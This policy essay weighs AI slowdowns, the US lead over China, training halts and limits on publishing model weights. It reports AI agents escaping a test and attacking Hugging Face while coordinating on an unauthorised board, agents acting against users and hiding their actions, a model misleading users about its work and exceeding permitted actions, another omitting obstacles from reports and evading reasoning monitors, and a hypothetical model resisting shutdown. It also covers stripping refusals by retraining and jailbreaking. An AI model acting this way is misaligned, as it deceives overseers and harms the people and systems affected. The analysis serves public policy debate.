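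Lifland and his colleagues at the AI Futures Project want the United States to pause AI research and development on its own as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that it is serious. The United States would then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless. They would then develop AI as slowly as they could without losing to China, while the government looked for ways to slow China down.

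Amodei rejects a pause because he doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, and because he thinks careful companies can build it safely. Lifland suspects that Amodei hopes to make the risk very small with a slowdown in the United States alone. Lifland doesn't think that would be enough, because he expects making superintelligence safe to take many years, much longer than the American lead. He thinks a deal with China will probably be necessary at some point. If he is right about the time needed, the lead alone would give the United States enough time to negotiate a deal but not to finish the safety research.

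Pausing first could also weaken the American position in those negotiations. A follower gains most when the leader stops alone. If the United States had already paused, China would have without conditions what it might otherwise have accepted limits of its own to get. The United States would have to persuade China by threatening to resume, and that threat would be quite believable because the chips and staff would still be there. But China would have time to catch up while the talks continued. The START I arms treaty took nine years from the first talks to signature. An AI agreement would have to come much faster, and how much faster depends on how far behind China is.

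### How far behind Chinese developers are

In December 2026 ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, estimated that Chinese laboratories were six to seven months behind American ones, and that they would be 13 to 14 months behind if they had no American work to follow.

The first number comes mainly from Epoch AI, which compares the release dates of models of similar ability and finds an average gap of about seven months. Release dates probably understate the American lead, because OpenAI and Anthropic often keep their best models to themselves for months, while Chinese developers tend to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk suggests adding about two months for this, which would make the real gap eight or nine months.

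The second number comes mainly from the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank. It estimates that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much computing power as the leading Chinese ones, including what the Chinese rent abroad. From the past relationship between computing power and capability, it calculates that this advantage alone should produce a lead of about 13 months. The relationship behind such a conversion can be written as:

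lead in years = ln(ratio of computing power) ÷ ln(yearly growth in effective computing power)

Effective computing power is the raw amount multiplied by the gains from better methods. A 16-fold advantage gives a 13-month lead if effective computing power grows about 13-fold a year. That rate is plausible, since the world's chip capacity has been growing 3.3-fold a year and, with methods improving 3.5-fold a year, effective computing power would grow about 12-fold.

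The observed gap is only about half of those 13 months. The Institute for Progress attributes the difference to distillation, which it thinks saves Chinese developers around 6.5 months. It bases that estimate partly on experiments in which DeepSeek trained small models on the answers of its larger R1 model. This evidence is thin because DeepSeek was copying its own model and could see all of its reasoning, whereas a company that distils a rival's model usually sees much less. ChinaTalk reports that other estimates are in a similar range but vary a good deal.

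### What Chinese developers take from American ones

ChinaTalk prefers the term "drafting", from cycling, where a rider close behind another uses less energy because the leader blocks the wind. A follower can draft by distilling the leader's models, copying methods the leader has shown to work, stealing secrets, or waiting for prices to fall. Frontier companies pay a premium for new training data and reinforcement-learning environments, and the suppliers often sell the same material more widely and far more cheaply some months later. For these reasons, ChinaTalk's author thinks drafting is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months.

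In February 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Chinese companies had collected about 16 million exchanges with Claude, each a request and its answer, for distillation. MiniMax collected roughly 13 million of these, concentrating on agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software with little supervision. A campaign that Anthropic attributed to Alibaba in September involved 151 million exchanges and also focused on software.

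OpenAI and Anthropic have started to defend against distillation by hiding their models' full reasoning and trying to detect customers who are harvesting answers. Anthropic says early evidence suggests that this has reduced the data distillers obtain by 90% to 99%. OpenAI says its own testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54% to under 1%. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways around the defences. Resellers in China already offer access to Claude through foreign intermediaries, and some sell their customers' conversations as training data.

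Coding ability is particularly hard to protect from copying. When a model edits files and runs tests on a customer's computer, the customer has to be able to see what it does. A rival using the model can record those actions, run the code to check whether they worked, and train on the successful ones without seeing the model's hidden reasoning. Coding is also where China appears to be closest to the United States, and most AI research is coding. The average gap may therefore make the United States' lead look safer than it is in the field that matters most for automated research.

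Chinese companies may also have caught up through greater efficiency, since a shortage of chips gives them a reason to find methods that need less computing power. ChinaTalk doubts that this explains much, because companies with more chips can run more experiments and Chinese improvements in efficiency spread to American developers too. If efficiency did explain most of the catching up, Chinese developers would depend less on American progress, and an American slowdown would be riskier.

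### What an American slowdown would cost

ChinaTalk concludes that the United States could slow down alone and probably keep its lead. If Chinese progress depends partly on American progress, China would slow down too. Each further step in capability also takes several times as much computing power as the last, so giving up a large share of computing power delays progress less than one might expect.

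The table uses the formula above to give a rough estimate of the lead American developers would eventually have if they cut the computing power they use to improve models and Chinese developers did not. It starts from the 16-fold advantage and leaves out drafting, which would shorten the visible lead.

| Share of computing power kept | Advantage over China | Resulting lead |
|---|---|---|
| All | 16-fold | 13 months |
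| Half | 8-fold | 10 months |
| A quarter | 4-fold | 6.5 months |
| A tenth | 1.6-fold | 2 months |
| A twentieth | 0.8-fold | China ahead by 1 month |

American developers would lose only about three months of their lead over China if they gave up half their computing power, but nearly all of it if they kept only a tenth. The AI Futures Project has suggested a stricter limit, which could leave as little as 5% of a company's computing power for making its models more capable. Companies already use much of their computing power to serve customers, so the cut to development would be less than twentyfold, but such a rule could still eliminate most of the lead if China didn't adopt it.

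ChinaTalk thinks that delaying the release of finished models, instead of halting training, would probably preserve the real gap between American and Chinese developers. If learning from released American models saves Chinese developers six months, and American companies keep each new model private for six months longer, Chinese developers have older models to learn from and lose roughly as much as the Americans do. This works only if the unreleased models are safe from theft, which is one reason Anthropic's work on protecting its weights matters beyond its own business. The delay would not slow research inside the American companies, which could still use the new models themselves.

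ChinaTalk's two scenarios are about slowing down, and its reassuring conclusion doesn't extend to a full halt. If American developers stopped training entirely, Chinese developers would eventually match the last American models. If following those models sped up their progress the whole way, this would take about seven months, the present gap in public models. If that help ended immediately, they should catch up in about 14 months using their own computing power. Adding two months for models that American companies haven't released makes the range roughly nine to 16 months. Chinese developers would then take the lead, though their progress might slow with nobody ahead to follow.

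### The case against any slowdown

American officials and technology executives have repeatedly argued that any slowdown risks giving China a decisive strategic advantage. President Trump rejected a slowdown in September for much the same reason.

The best evidence for this view is the small size of the lead, which Amodei himself puts at six to 12 months. If all American companies matched Anthropic's six-week delay, they would use up between an eighth and a quarter of it. Chinese developers also have a growing domestic supply of chips, as well as chips they rent or smuggle, and Beijing has given no sign that it would slow down in return. If AI soon speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could matter much more than it does today, because whoever automates research first might pull away from everyone else.

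The argument is stronger against an early pause, because the United States can use its lead only once. If it uses a year of that lead to pause now, it will not have that year later, when the systems may be more dangerous and researchers may know better what to do with the time. Someone who takes the risks seriously could therefore oppose an early pause and want to save the lead for a late one.

Supporters of a slowdown can accept all of this and still reject the word "any". A short lead rules out a long halt by one country, but on the estimates above, the United States would stay ahead if it delayed by some weeks or halved the computing power for new models. Amodei similarly writes that slowing from "extremely fast" to "only somewhat fast" gives up relatively little strategic advantage. People who say the lead must be saved for later also assume that somebody will decide to use it then. By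 that time, competition may be stronger, and the companies would have even larger commitments to meet.

If the new defences against distillation hold, China could fall further behind even without a change in American policy, towards the 13 or 14 months that its own computing power would imply. The United States would then have a larger lead to draw on if it slowed down. But Chinese developers would also be relying more on their own work, so an American slowdown would slow them less.

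## What would a halt on new training prevent, and what would it leave in place?

If the United States and China agreed to halt large training runs and both kept the agreement, the halt would prevent harm from models that nobody has trained yet. It would do much less about harm from the models people are already running.

### Larger models and their dangers

Without training runs above the limit, developers wouldn't get larger pretrained models to build products on or to help design the next models. *Technical Requirements for Halting Dangerous AI Activities* (Barnett, Scher and Abecassis, 2025) names four dangers that a halt should avert. AI systems might pursue goals of their own and escape human control, criminals or terrorists might use them to design weapons, rival states might go to war over them, and a small group might use them to take power permanently. The paper connects these dangers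 with systems that substantially outperform human experts in many fields.

A halt could prevent the training of a future model that would be especially hard to stop once it existed. Barnett describes a model that could obtain its own computing power, copy its weights to new servers and adapt to attempts to shut it down. He cites a RAND report on extreme responses, such as setting off electromagnetic pulses at high altitude or shutting down the global internet, and warns that even these might fail. Preventing the training run would be far less disruptive than such measures.

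OpenAI's ratings of its own models suggest how quickly new models can bring new dangers. In February 2026 OpenAI released the first model it treated as having "High" capability in cybersecurity. Astra reached the next level, "Critical", in September, meaning it can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws across well-protected systems, according to Axios. In November GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model OpenAI had released with a High rating for AI self-improvement, as Zvi reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. A halt early in the year would have prevented the last two steps if it had covered the training of both Astra models.

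A halt would also give safety researchers time. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety*, Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but was writing in a personal capacity, argues that developers need enough time at each stage to learn how to build the next stage's systems safely, even if AI systems do most of the research. The time is useful only if researchers can keep experimenting. Carlsmith expects that an agreement that allows this, and later approves further steps, would be harder to design than one that stops everything.

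But a halt would block safer models along with more dangerous ones. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a test of whether a model goes beyond its authorised target when a task is difficult or impossible. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that the older GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, while Astra never did. OpenAI also found that Astra responded more safely to harmful requests. If a halt had begun before Astra's training, customers would still be using the older model.

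This objection is weaker than those scores suggest. Astra can often recognise a test, so its perfect score may not predict its behaviour elsewhere. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, was not clearly better either. According to OpenAI's safety report, which Zvi quotes, it did about as well as Astra on most alignment tests, but it was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting its work and, in some tests, was better at evading monitoring of its written reasoning.

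### Models already in use

Barnett would let people keep running existing models because he considers them not catastrophically dangerous. If a developer trained a model that was, governments would have to watch for forbidden uses or allow only approved models, and they would have to track even small clusters able to run it. Barnett and colleagues expect controls on training to become less relevant once dangerous systems exist. A late halt could therefore stop all new training and still leave the most dangerous models in use. Astra's Critical rating makes Barnett's assumption about existing models less secure, though it doesn't show that a catastrophically dangerous model already exists.

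The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is the clearest case of serious harm from models that already existed. OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and a stronger, unreleased model, both adjusted to refuse fewer hacking requests, according to ITPro's *An ‘unprecedented cyber incident’*. Agents running on these models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, exposing internal datasets and users' credentials. InfoQ's *Independent Investigation of Hugging Face Incident Reveals How Agents Collaborated and Behaved* (2026) reports that about 700 agents took part, although OpenAI had meant to keep them isolated from one another. They coordinated the attack over several days on an unauthorised message board, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026).

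A training halt starting on 1 July would have left both models on OpenAI's machines, and the company could still have run the same test. Such attacks may not need the newest models. Matt Suiche, an engineer at the security company Tolmo, said his firm's agents had achieved similar results with older ones, according to Geo News' *OpenAI AI models went rogue during testing, triggering 'unprecedented' breach* (2026). In May, METR had already documented 44 incidents in which agents at major developers deliberately acted against their users' intentions, as The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports. Some of the agents had escaped their test environments or tried to hide what they had done.

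In an example from the AI Futures Project, a company catches a model trying to make its successor loyal to it. Slowing down would help the company, but it would first need to take the model out of use, which a halt on training doesn't require.

People could also keep misusing the models that companies host. OpenAI trains its models to refuse dangerous requests, runs separate programs that look for abuse, and later searches its records for offenders. During a halt, it could strengthen the last two defenses without changing the model's weights, but improving the refusals may take more training. Before releasing GPT-6.2, OpenAI found that the new models had become easier to trick into helping with harmful requests, and adjusted what they would refuse. A halt that forbade every change to existing weights could block such repairs, so it would need an exception for them.

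Those defences don't protect downloaded copies. A halt would stop Tindal from training a larger model to publish, but anyone with its first model could keep using it, for helpful or harmful purposes.

Theft is a danger mainly for closed models. If a closed model is about a terabyte, as the top open ones are, a thief with access to the file and a one-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in a little over two hours. Training adds to the risk because developers save many versions of the weights and keep copies on many machines. A halt would prevent the theft of new frontier models by stopping developers from making them. But it could make existing models more attractive to thieves, because a model stolen at the start of a ten-year halt could stay near the frontier for much longer than one stolen during a race, which may be out of date within a year.

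Employers could also keep replacing workers with existing models. OpenAI advertises Astra for updating customer records, filling in online forms and testing software. Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use, taking about 40 minutes per task. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% and took about 75 minutes. Employers usually need years to reorganise work around a new tool, so job losses could continue long after the last large training run. But workers would be adapting to tools that changed more slowly.

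Some kinds of halt might even speed up the losses. The strictest version of the AI Futures Project's proposal would require companies to use all their computing power to serve outside customers or leave it idle. Marlow would then have a strong reason to cut prices and attract more customers, including employers who had found its model too expensive.

### Better tools around the same model

A model can also become more capable after training stops, because engineers can improve the software around it without changing its weights. This software, often called a harness, controls what text the model sees and which tools it can use. It can let the model search the web or run a program, and it can store notes from earlier in a long task.

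Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much the harness can matter. The test uses unfamiliar interactive puzzles that come without instructions, all of which humans can solve. The ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, published Astra's results on 3 September 2026 in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness the foundation uses to compare models from different companies, and 99.9% with a harness that used OpenAI's own features for managing the text the model can see. OpenAI gave the 99.9% figure when it launched the model.

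The comparison shows that different software can raise a model's score by 37 percentage points without new training. A halt would not have forbidden the better harness. Someone who set a capability limit at 70% and measured Astra with the standard harness would have judged it safely below the limit, even though it could already exceed 70% with the better one.

This result doesn't show that Astra improved over time, since both scores date from the same day. It is also weak evidence about other models or ordinary work, because OpenAI designed those features for its own models, and good note-keeping may matter more in a long puzzle than in most jobs. Better software also can't replace training altogether. When the test came out in March, the best frontier model scored about 0.5%, so newer models account for much of the rise to 62.7%. It is unknown how much a better harness would have raised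 the March models' scores.

### More computing power per answer

A model can also do better if its user lets it work for longer. It can write out more steps before answering, or make many attempts and keep the best. If each attempt has the same independent chance of success and the user can recognise a correct answer, then:

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − chance per attempt)^(number of attempts)

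A model that solves a problem 5% of the time would succeed at least once in 50 independent attempts about 92% of the time. Repeated attempts work well for programming and hacking, because the user can run the code and see whether it works. They are much less useful for a business plan, which the user can't check quickly. The 92% figure would also be lower if the attempts repeat the same mistake, and extra attempts don't help with a problem the model can't solve at all.

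Fifty attempts cost about 50 times as much as one, but a halt would make them easier to afford because Marlow could switch its 150,000 chips from training to inference. If engineers also halved the cost of inference, the same budget would pay for 100 attempts, raising the chance of success to more than 99%.

### Further post-training

How much post-training could still achieve depends on the compute limit. The treaty draft by Scher and colleagues would allow 10^23 FLOP of post-training on an existing model, one five-thousandth of the compute used in the Grok 4 training run. If the model uses 100 billion weights for each token, at six FLOP per weight per token, that would be enough to train on about 170 billion tokens of text, or roughly a million novels.

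Reinforcement learning would use up the allowance faster. If the rule also counted the ten attempts behind each update in the earlier Marlow example, each token of training would take 26 FLOP per weight instead of six, and the allowance would cover about 38 billion tokens. That would probably be enough to teach a model a specialised skill or correct an unwanted behaviour, but developers could not repeat the very large reinforcement-learning runs behind recent frontier models.

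A halt that restricted only pretraining would not limit post-training. Barnett and colleagues therefore treat the power to restrict post-training as separate from the power to restrict training or inference, and think governments may need to restrict post-training if existing models are already risky.

### The case of GPT-6.1 Astra

OpenAI planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October 2026. The model wrote better than GPT-6 Astra and could handle complex jobs on its own. But in internal tests it sometimes misled users about what it had done, carried on without asking when that could be risky, or used outside services when that could be risky, according to Digital Trends' *OpenAI cancels its next AI model because it couldn’t be trusted*. In late September OpenAI cancelled the release because the model did not meet the company's safety standards, Moon (2026) reported in *OpenAI reportedly cancels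 GPT-6.1 Astra's release over deceptive behavior*.

Cancelling the release kept the model from customers but did not undo its training. OpenAI hopes to reuse the pretrained base model for future GPT-6 models, according to Digital Trends. The company would lose little of what it had spent on pretraining if it did so. On 17 November it released GPT-6.2 Astra, which could be one of those models.

OpenAI had also paused training on its most capable models that September, after an agent got around its internet restrictions. It described the pause as separate from its decision to cancel the release. GPT-6 Astra stayed on sale during the pause, and cancelling the release did not prevent OpenAI from training again. By mid-November it had resumed training with the models' internet access cut off, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

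If a legal halt on training had begun on 1 October, OpenAI could still have released GPT-6.1 Astra, because the model was already finished. But if the halt also covered post-training, OpenAI might not have been allowed to retrain the model to correct its faults. It would then have had to choose between selling a flawed model and writing off the investment. A halt should therefore include a rule for finished but unreleased models, or at least allow companies to fix them.

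A company can still use a model that it withholds from customers. OpenAI used the GPT-6.2 models internally before releasing them, as Zvi notes, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face were also running inside the company. An unreleased model can still write code for its developer, help with research or escape from a test.

### Three measures against seven harms

The table compares halting training with restricting release and restricting running, assuming governments could enforce all three. Restricting release here applies only to publishing new weights. Restricting running means controlling which models anyone, including the developer, may run and for what purposes.

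| Harm | Halting training | Restricting release | Restricting running |
|---|---|---|---|
| More capable successors | Prevents those that need a run above the limit, but not gains from smaller runs. | Doesn't prevent them, because developers can train and use them privately. | Removes much of the reason to train them, because their owners couldn't use them freely. |
| Misuse of hosted models | Prevents misuse of future models only, because current ones stay on sale. | Has almost no effect, because customers never receive the weights. | Reduces it by making companies block dangerous uses. |
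| Misuse of published weights | Prevents larger open models, but people keep the ones they have. | Prevents new downloads, but not the use of earlier ones. | Would stop it, but only if governments could find everyone running a private copy. |
| Agents acting outside their limits | Prevents incidents with stronger agents and during large training runs, but not with existing agents. | Would not have stopped the Hugging Face attack, which began inside OpenAI. | Reduces it by limiting which agents run and what they can reach. |
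| Theft of weights | Means fewer new models to steal, but keeps existing ones valuable for longer. | Doesn't protect closed models, whose owners had no plans to publish them. | Makes stolen weights less useful, because thieves would need chips that nobody monitors. |
| Job loss | Prevents losses that only better models would cause. | Has little effect, because employers can pay for hosted models. | Could prevent most of it, but employers and customers would lose the benefits too. |
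| AI-assisted research | Stops large test runs, but existing models can still look for better methods. | Denies new models to outsiders, but developers can use their own. | Could forbid it directly, if inspectors could recognise it. |

Restricting the running of models has the widest reach because a model can't do anything until someone runs it. It would also affect the most people, since a rule that stopped a criminal could also require a hospital to get permission for its software. A halt on training affects a few companies and acts before a dangerous model exists, which is its main advantage over the other two measures.

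The tools for these measures are at different stages. Barnett and colleagues see no technical obstacle to limiting the release of weights or to giving selected users controlled access to a hosted model, but they expect secure storage of weights to take significant work. Stolen or published weights would be less dangerous if models ran only on particular hardware or could not be retrained for harmful purposes. In 2025 they rated both ideas at their lowest level of readiness, meaning that neither had even a working prototype.

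## Should the release of model weights be restricted?

Restricting release is simpler to carry out than the other two measures. Tindal, the hypothetical company in Singapore, only has to cancel next month's upload, and nobody needs to count its chips. But the restriction has to come before publication, and it has no effect on publishers who ignore it. Its value depends mostly on how soon someone else would publish an equally good model.

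### What publication gives away

The developer of a closed model can read its customers' requests, refuse some of them, close accounts and fix a fault for everyone at once. It can also withdraw the model, as Anthropic did in June 2026, when a US government order led it to switch off its two most capable models for all users worldwide.

A publisher of weights has none of these powers. After the release of Stable Diffusion 1.5, an image generator, people discovered that it could produce child sexual abuse material. Its distributors eventually withdrew it, but copies still circulate widely, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. Tindal can count downloads of its first model, but it can't see how the hospital in Porto or a criminal uses a downloaded copy.

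Publishing the weights also makes a model's safeguards easier to get around. Developers train a model to refuse dangerous requests, but the refusals are stored in the weights, and anyone who has the weights can train them further. Researchers have repeatedly found that a modest amount of extra training removes most refusals and leaves the model's abilities largely intact. *Beyond the Binary* (2026), a survey of open-weight AI and its regulation, lists this as one of two ways around the safeguards, along with jailbreaking, which means wording a request so that the model fails to refuse it. Jailbreaking works on closed models too, but their developers can watch for it. Someone running a downloaded model can also leave out the separate programs that screen for abuse.

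DeepSeek, one of the best-known Chinese publishers of model weights, tested its V3 and R1 models and reported in *Nature* in 2025 that open-source systems were particularly vulnerable to malicious attacks, according to Security Boulevard's *DeepSeek Reveals AI Safety Risks in Landmark Study* (2025).

### Making safeguards harder to remove

Some researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive further training. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Tamirisa et al., 2024) describes training a model against simulated attempts to remove its safeguards. The safeguards then withstood hundreds of steps of retraining. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi et al., 2024) tested this defence and a similar one, and found that small changes in how the attacker retrained the model could defeat them.

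Another approach is to keep the model from learning the dangerous material. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, filtered text about dangerous biology out of the pretraining data for models with 6.9 billion weights. The models substantially resisted retraining on up to 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times what earlier defences had withstood, and did no worse on unrelated tests. But they could still use dangerous information if someone supplied it, for example through a search tool. They were also very small by current standards, and a frontier model might work out some of the missing facts from related ones that the filter left in.

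Filtering training data probably works better for biology than for hacking. A model can program very well without knowing much about biological viruses, but a model that can find software flaws to fix them can usually find them for an attacker too. Alibaba and Tencent have nevertheless released advanced models with reduced offensive cyber abilities, according to *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*, from the Bulgarian news site Actualno. These reductions are much less useful if further training can restore the abilities.

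### How far open models lag

Chinese companies publish most of the leading open-weight models. In September 2026 Xiaomi claimed the highest open-weight score on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, which combines many tests, with 46.3 for its MiMo-V2.6-Pro. Z.ai's GLM-5.3 had 45 and Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 had 44. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, a closed model, led the whole index with 58. DeepSeek and Alibaba also have a very large following. On OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models, Chinese open-weight models accounted for under 2% of traffic in late 2024 and roughly 61% of usage among the top models in 2026, as Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) report in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations of the U.S. AI Industry?* OpenRouter's customers switch between models more readily than most, so the share elsewhere is probably lower.

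Epoch AI estimates that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models, puts the gap at four to seven months on cyber tasks. Epoch AI's figure is a little surprising, since its average gap between Chinese and American models is about seven months and most leading open models are Chinese. The two comparisons presumably cover different models and periods, and neither is accurate to the month. Both leave out models that closed developers have finished but not released.

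OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026 with a Critical rating for cybersecurity. If the institute's range holds, somebody will be able to publish the weights of a model with similar hacking skills between January and April 2027. By keeping Astra's weights private, OpenAI therefore gives defenders roughly four to seven months to prepare. A law forbidding American companies to publish such weights would hardly change those dates, because the companies most likely to publish them are in China. It would not help much if all but one of the leading Chinese publishers stopped, because their best models are so similar in capability.

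The delay could be much longer if every major publisher withheld its weights. The public would then have to wait until a developer with a smaller budget could train an equally good model. By the erosion formula used earlier for a compute cap, a developer with a tenth of the computing power would need about two years if efficiency triples each year and about 15 months if it grows sixfold. At the highest estimate, sixtyfold, the wait falls back to about seven months.

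A halt on training would keep published weights, like stolen ones, valuable for longer. Tindal's next model could stay near the frontier for years instead of months, which would make it more useful to the hospital and to anyone planning an attack.

### The case for restriction

The simplest argument for delaying the release of a model's weights is that release can't be undone if the model turns out to be dangerous. A developer that waits can still publish the weights if the model turns out to be harmless. Waiting therefore has some value while the dangers are uncertain and testers are still learning how to measure them, even if the model is probably safe.

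Tests of closed models suggest what open models will soon be able to do. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) reports that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI all disclosed between June and August 2025 that their advanced models often exceeded human experts in biological knowledge. With a lag of about four months, open models would have reached a similar level around the end of that year. The companies' results make it hard to argue that the models lack the knowledge, but they establish less about biological weapons than the comparison with experts suggests, because a model that can answer expert questions may not be able to guide a beginner through laboratory work, which involves materials and manual skill.

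The evidence on hacking is more direct. OpenAI could make the models behind the Hugging Face attack refuse fewer hacking requests because it had their weights, and anyone who downloads an open model can change it in the same way. The closed models in that attack were stronger than any open model then available, but the institute estimates that this lead lasts only months.

Many publishers also release models with little visible testing. Actualno cites an October 2026 analysis by the research firm SemiAnalysis, which counted 857 models from nine leading Chinese AI companies and found published safety results for 3.6% of them, or about 31. Some companies may test models without publishing the results, and many of the 857 are probably too weak to matter. Transformer says DeepSeek's V3.2 was unlikely to be dangerous, and that there are few known concrete cases of people using DeepSeek's models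 to cause serious harm, despite reports of some cyberattacks. But it raises the concern that a company that doesn't routinely test its models won't notice when one becomes dangerous.

One release also defeats everyone else's caution. Suppose ten companies can each build a model that would be dangerous in public hands, and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it safe to publish. If they decide independently, the chance that at least one publishes is 65%. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse, because the outcome depends on the most optimistic company rather than the average judgement. Companies read the same research and watch each other, so their decisions aren't fully independent and the true figure would be lower. But it rises with every new company that reaches the frontier. This is a reason for a common rule, and it explains why a rule that leaves out a few publishers accomplishes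 so little.

Barnett argues that if a developer shared dangerous weights with a limited group, authorities might still stop the weights from spreading further, although it would be extremely hard to confirm that nobody had made another copy. Once thousands of people have downloaded the weights, authorities can no longer contain them.

Open weights can strengthen a rival country too. Many Chinese laboratories started from Meta's open Llama model when they began building language models in earnest after ChatGPT appeared, according to Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek*. Some of the Chinese open models that now worry American officials are therefore descended from an American one.

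### Marginal risk

Opponents of restriction reply that a dangerous ability matters only if release adds to what people can already do. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues made this argument influential in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024). They defined marginal risk as the extra risk from an open model compared with closed models and older technology such as web search:

marginal risk = expected harm if the weights are published − expected harm if they are not

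To estimate the marginal risk of releasing a model's weights, an analyst has to identify a specific threat, work out how serious it already is and how well existing defences cope, and then find evidence of what the open model adds. The analyst must also ask how easily defenders could adapt, and state the assumptions behind the estimate. Kapoor and colleagues found that most earlier studies of misuse had skipped some of these steps. A study showing that a model can write a convincing phishing email, for instance, is little evidence of added risk if criminals already write convincing emails and spam filters catch most of them either way. The researchers concluded that the existing research was too weak to establish how large or small the marginal risk was.

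In 2025, before releasing its gpt-oss models, OpenAI ran one of the more careful tests of what attackers could do with open weights. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025) describes how the company retrained the larger model to be as capable as it could make it at biology and hacking, as a determined attacker might. The retrained model still did worse than o3, a closed model that OpenAI rated below its High capability threshold in both areas. Compared with other open models, it may have added slightly to what people could do in biology, but it did not advance the frontier much. OpenAI treated this as a reason to release the weights. The test was a good one because it measured the model attackers could make as well as the version OpenAI planned to release. But it covered only one model from 2025, and OpenAI, which ran the test, wanted to release that model.

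Judging releases by their marginal risk has a weakness, because the baseline moves. Each publisher compares its model with the best one already available and can honestly report a small difference. But if every release is 5% more capable than the last in some dangerous skill, ten releases add up to a 63% increase. Comparison with the previous model is the right way for a publisher to decide whether its own release does harm, but a government deciding how much danger it can accept has to look at the total.

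Criminals can misuse closed models too, so the choice of baseline also matters when judging the risk of open ones. The US order against Anthropic's models followed a report that researchers had found a way past their safeguards, and a criminal who can do that has less need of an open model. But Anthropic could respond by switching the models off. A fair comparison between open and closed models has to consider both how closed models' safeguards fail and how quickly the developer can respond.

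### What restriction would cost

Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026) is the broadest statement of the case against restriction. More than 230 companies and organisations, including Google, Meta, Nvidia and OpenAI, have signed the letter, which is dated 24 July. The signatories accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" and that modified copies are hard to trace or reverse. They argue that defenders need models as good as the attackers', that closed models can fail in ways outsiders can't detect, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

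The argument about defence is strong for software. A company that wants to find flaws in its own systems may be unwilling to send its code to a competitor's servers, and it may need a model that doesn't refuse to write an attack. Developers can instead give vetted defenders special access to closed models. In June 2026 the US government let Anthropic deploy its most capable model to a set of American organisations that run critical infrastructure. Small firms and foreign hospitals face the same attackers but are unlikely to get such access.

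Safety research depends on open weights. Researchers need a model's weights to study how it works internally, and they need the same weights to repeat an experiment two years later, but a company can change or retire a hosted model at any time. Much of the work on durable safeguards would have been impossible without open models. However, many of these experiments use small or older models, so this argument doesn't require the newest models to be open.

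The signatories also compare open weights with open-source software, where many readers find and fix faults, but faults in weights are harder to find. Nobody can read a trillion weights the way a programmer reads source code to spot a mistake, and many publishers release neither the training data nor the code. If somebody finds a fault, the publisher can release a corrected version, but the people most likely to exploit the fault have no reason to install it.

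Competition is another reason to keep weights open, since customers can run a cheap model for routine work and pay for a frontier one only when they need it. Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, objects that open weights are "inherently decelerationist" because they discourage investment in frontier models. *Open Models, Closed Minds*, an International Center for Law & Economics article first published on Truth on the Market, recounts his objection and replies that customers will keep paying for frontier abilities if they still want them, and if they don't, they have judged the price too high. Supporters of a halt might conclude that, if Ball is right, banning open weights would make a halt harder to get by raising the return on training larger closed models.

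There are commercial interests on both sides of this dispute. Closed developers lose customers to free models, while companies that sell chips or cloud services gain when the models that run on them are free. These interests are no reason to dismiss either side's argument, but they make the number of signatories poor evidence that open weights are safe.

For many users the main benefit is privacy. The hospital in Porto can summarise patients' notes without sending them to another company. *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026), an article by lawyers in The Legal 500, lists control over data among the main reasons organisations adopt open models, along with cost and a wish to depend less on a few foreign suppliers. Canada's national AI strategy for 2026 gives similar reasons.

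When Anthropic's models became unavailable in June, businesses outside the United States saw that Washington could cut them off overnight. Sakana, a Japanese developer, began advertising a model with "frontier capability without the risk of export controls". Singapore's national model and the United Arab Emirates' K2-Think both build on Alibaba's Qwen, according to Graylin and Rosenwasser. Just Security points out that most governments and universities will never be able to train a frontier model. If American companies stopped publishing weights, these users would turn to Chinese models.

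An organisation that has downloaded a model can keep using it whatever the developer later decides, but it depends on the developer for new versions. One that builds everything on Qwen, for example, needs Alibaba to keep publishing weights, and by December 2026 at least one Chinese company had said that it might stop doing so.

### Rules short of a ban

Few prominent participants in the American debate defend a total ban on open-weight models. Anthropic and Nvidia both opposed one in July (SiliconANGLE, *Anthropic and Nvidia come out against blanket bans on open-weight AI models*, 2026). According to dri.es' *Responsibility follows control*, Amodei called open models without dangerous capabilities a public good and asked for mandatory safety tests on any sufficiently capable model, open or closed. The practical question is which models should have to pass a test and who should judge the results.

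DeepSeek published safety conditions for releasing the weights of its most capable models in December 2026. It will assess each new model separately for cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The table combines the accounts in TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026) and Inc. Russia.

| Level | Ability in a given risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
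|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard checks |
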